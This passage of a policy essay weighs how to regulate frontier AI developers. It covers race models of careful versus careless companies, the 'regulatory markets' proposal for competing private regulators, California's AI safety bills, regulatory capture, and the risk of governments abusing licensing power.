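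In general, two careful companies do better than two careless ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. They choose to be careful without a rule when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, a rule therefore helps when *p* is between 33% and 78%. With more than two companies, the upper threshold rises and a rule helps in more cases, because a single careless company can beat all the careful ones in the race.

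If the prize is far away, income from ordinary products matters more. Companies may then be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk can raise their average income.

The model also helps explain why small fines don't work. A company caught being careless loses its income for that round. In a short race, that income is tiny compared with the prize, so the chance of getting caught hardly affects what companies do.

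The main weakness is that Han and colleagues measure the benefit only to the companies in the race. In the top row, carelessness earns the two companies 20 more between them. If it also does more than 20 of harm to outsiders on average, society is better off with the rule. But customers may benefit from getting better products sooner. Strine thinks there is little to lose by going slowly, because he sees no urgent problem that rapid, careless AI development would solve. That is too sweeping if AI can speed up the search for medicines that some patients urgently need.

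### Private regulators that compete

Governments may lack the staff to write good rules for frontier AI. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as a way around this. Their system would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this.
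3. Every developer has to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules.
4. The government checks the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fail.

The private regulators would compete on cost and the quality of their methods. They could pay enough to attract experts, and they could change their rules faster than a legislature can. A developer would have to have a regulator, whereas it can choose whether to invite METR in.

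But developers would choose their regulators, and many would prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent lenient regulation by checking outcomes.

The government can judge private regulators by their results when harms are common. If one regulator's clients cause 500 cases of fraud a year and another's cause 50, the government will soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and a lax regulator allows 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 90% under the lax regulator, compared with 99% under one that meets the target. So the government would have to inspect how the regulators work, which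 takes much of the expertise it was trying to do without.

In a 2023 model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han found that it can backfire if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Companies learn to be just careful enough to avoid detection, which leaves regulators with little reason to improve their methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught.

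California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. An early version of the bill would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified them. That would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified and to look for the easiest certifier.

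### Capture, expertise and speed

Critics of regulation warn that large companies will end up controlling it. They could make the rules so demanding that small competitors can't comply, as Marc Andreessen fears, or too weak to matter.

The evidence from California points mostly to weak rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Steptoe notes that earlier proposals had included outside audits and a way to shut models down. The law affects small companies less, because most of its duties start at $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost $5 million, it would take 1% of revenue from a company of that size and 0.01% from one with $50 billion, so the law favours the largest developers, but only slightly.

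Strine would address lobbying by requiring a supermajority of shareholders to approve a company's political spending. The other shareholders could then block that spending even if the founders held a bare majority of the votes.

Officials may also know too little to judge what developers tell them. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York chose a financial regulator that is used to examining companies. Neither can easily match the salaries at a frontier developer, but a regulator could hire outside evaluators instead of inventing every test itself. It could also use the law to give them the access that METR now has only by invitation.

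Legislation is slow as well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and within seven months OpenAI's agents had exposed a gap in it. One solution is for legislators to set the goals and let an agency fill in the details, as New York has done. Under SB 53, by contrast, a California department can only recommend new definitions each year, and legislators then have to pass them. An agency can move faster, but voters have less control over it.

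### Foreign rivals and abuse of power

American rules can't bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States. If they slow American companies down, a foreign rival with weaker safeguards might take the lead. This objection has little force against disclosure requirements, which take developers almost no time to meet, but much more against limits on the pace of development.

Strine thinks companies have often weakened regulation by playing countries off against each other, so he wants the United States and Europe to work together. Europe's law shows that a large market can influence foreign companies on its own, because they have to obey its rules to sell there. That influence doesn't extend to models a developer uses only in its own country. A national limit could still reduce the danger without foreign cooperation. In Gan's model, a catastrophe was less likely even if only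 one company held back. It is harder to say whether a government would accept the risk of losing the race.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government might abuse its power over developers. Officials had to use laws written for other purposes to punish the company for keeping two restrictions, and Anthropic could challenge their actions in court. If officials had been able to refuse Anthropic a licence to train its next model, they would not have needed those laws. The refusal could have looked like an ordinary safety decision, and every month of delay would have hurt the company.

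Officials can do little damage with a rule that requires companies to publish test results, but much more with a vague power to refuse licences. Legislators can reduce the risk by writing the licensing criteria into the statute, giving the decision to an agency that the president doesn't direct, and guaranteeing a quick appeal to a court. But detailed criteria go out of date quickly, and courts may defer to the government when it cites national security, as the appeals court in Washington did when it upheld one of the designations against Anthropic.
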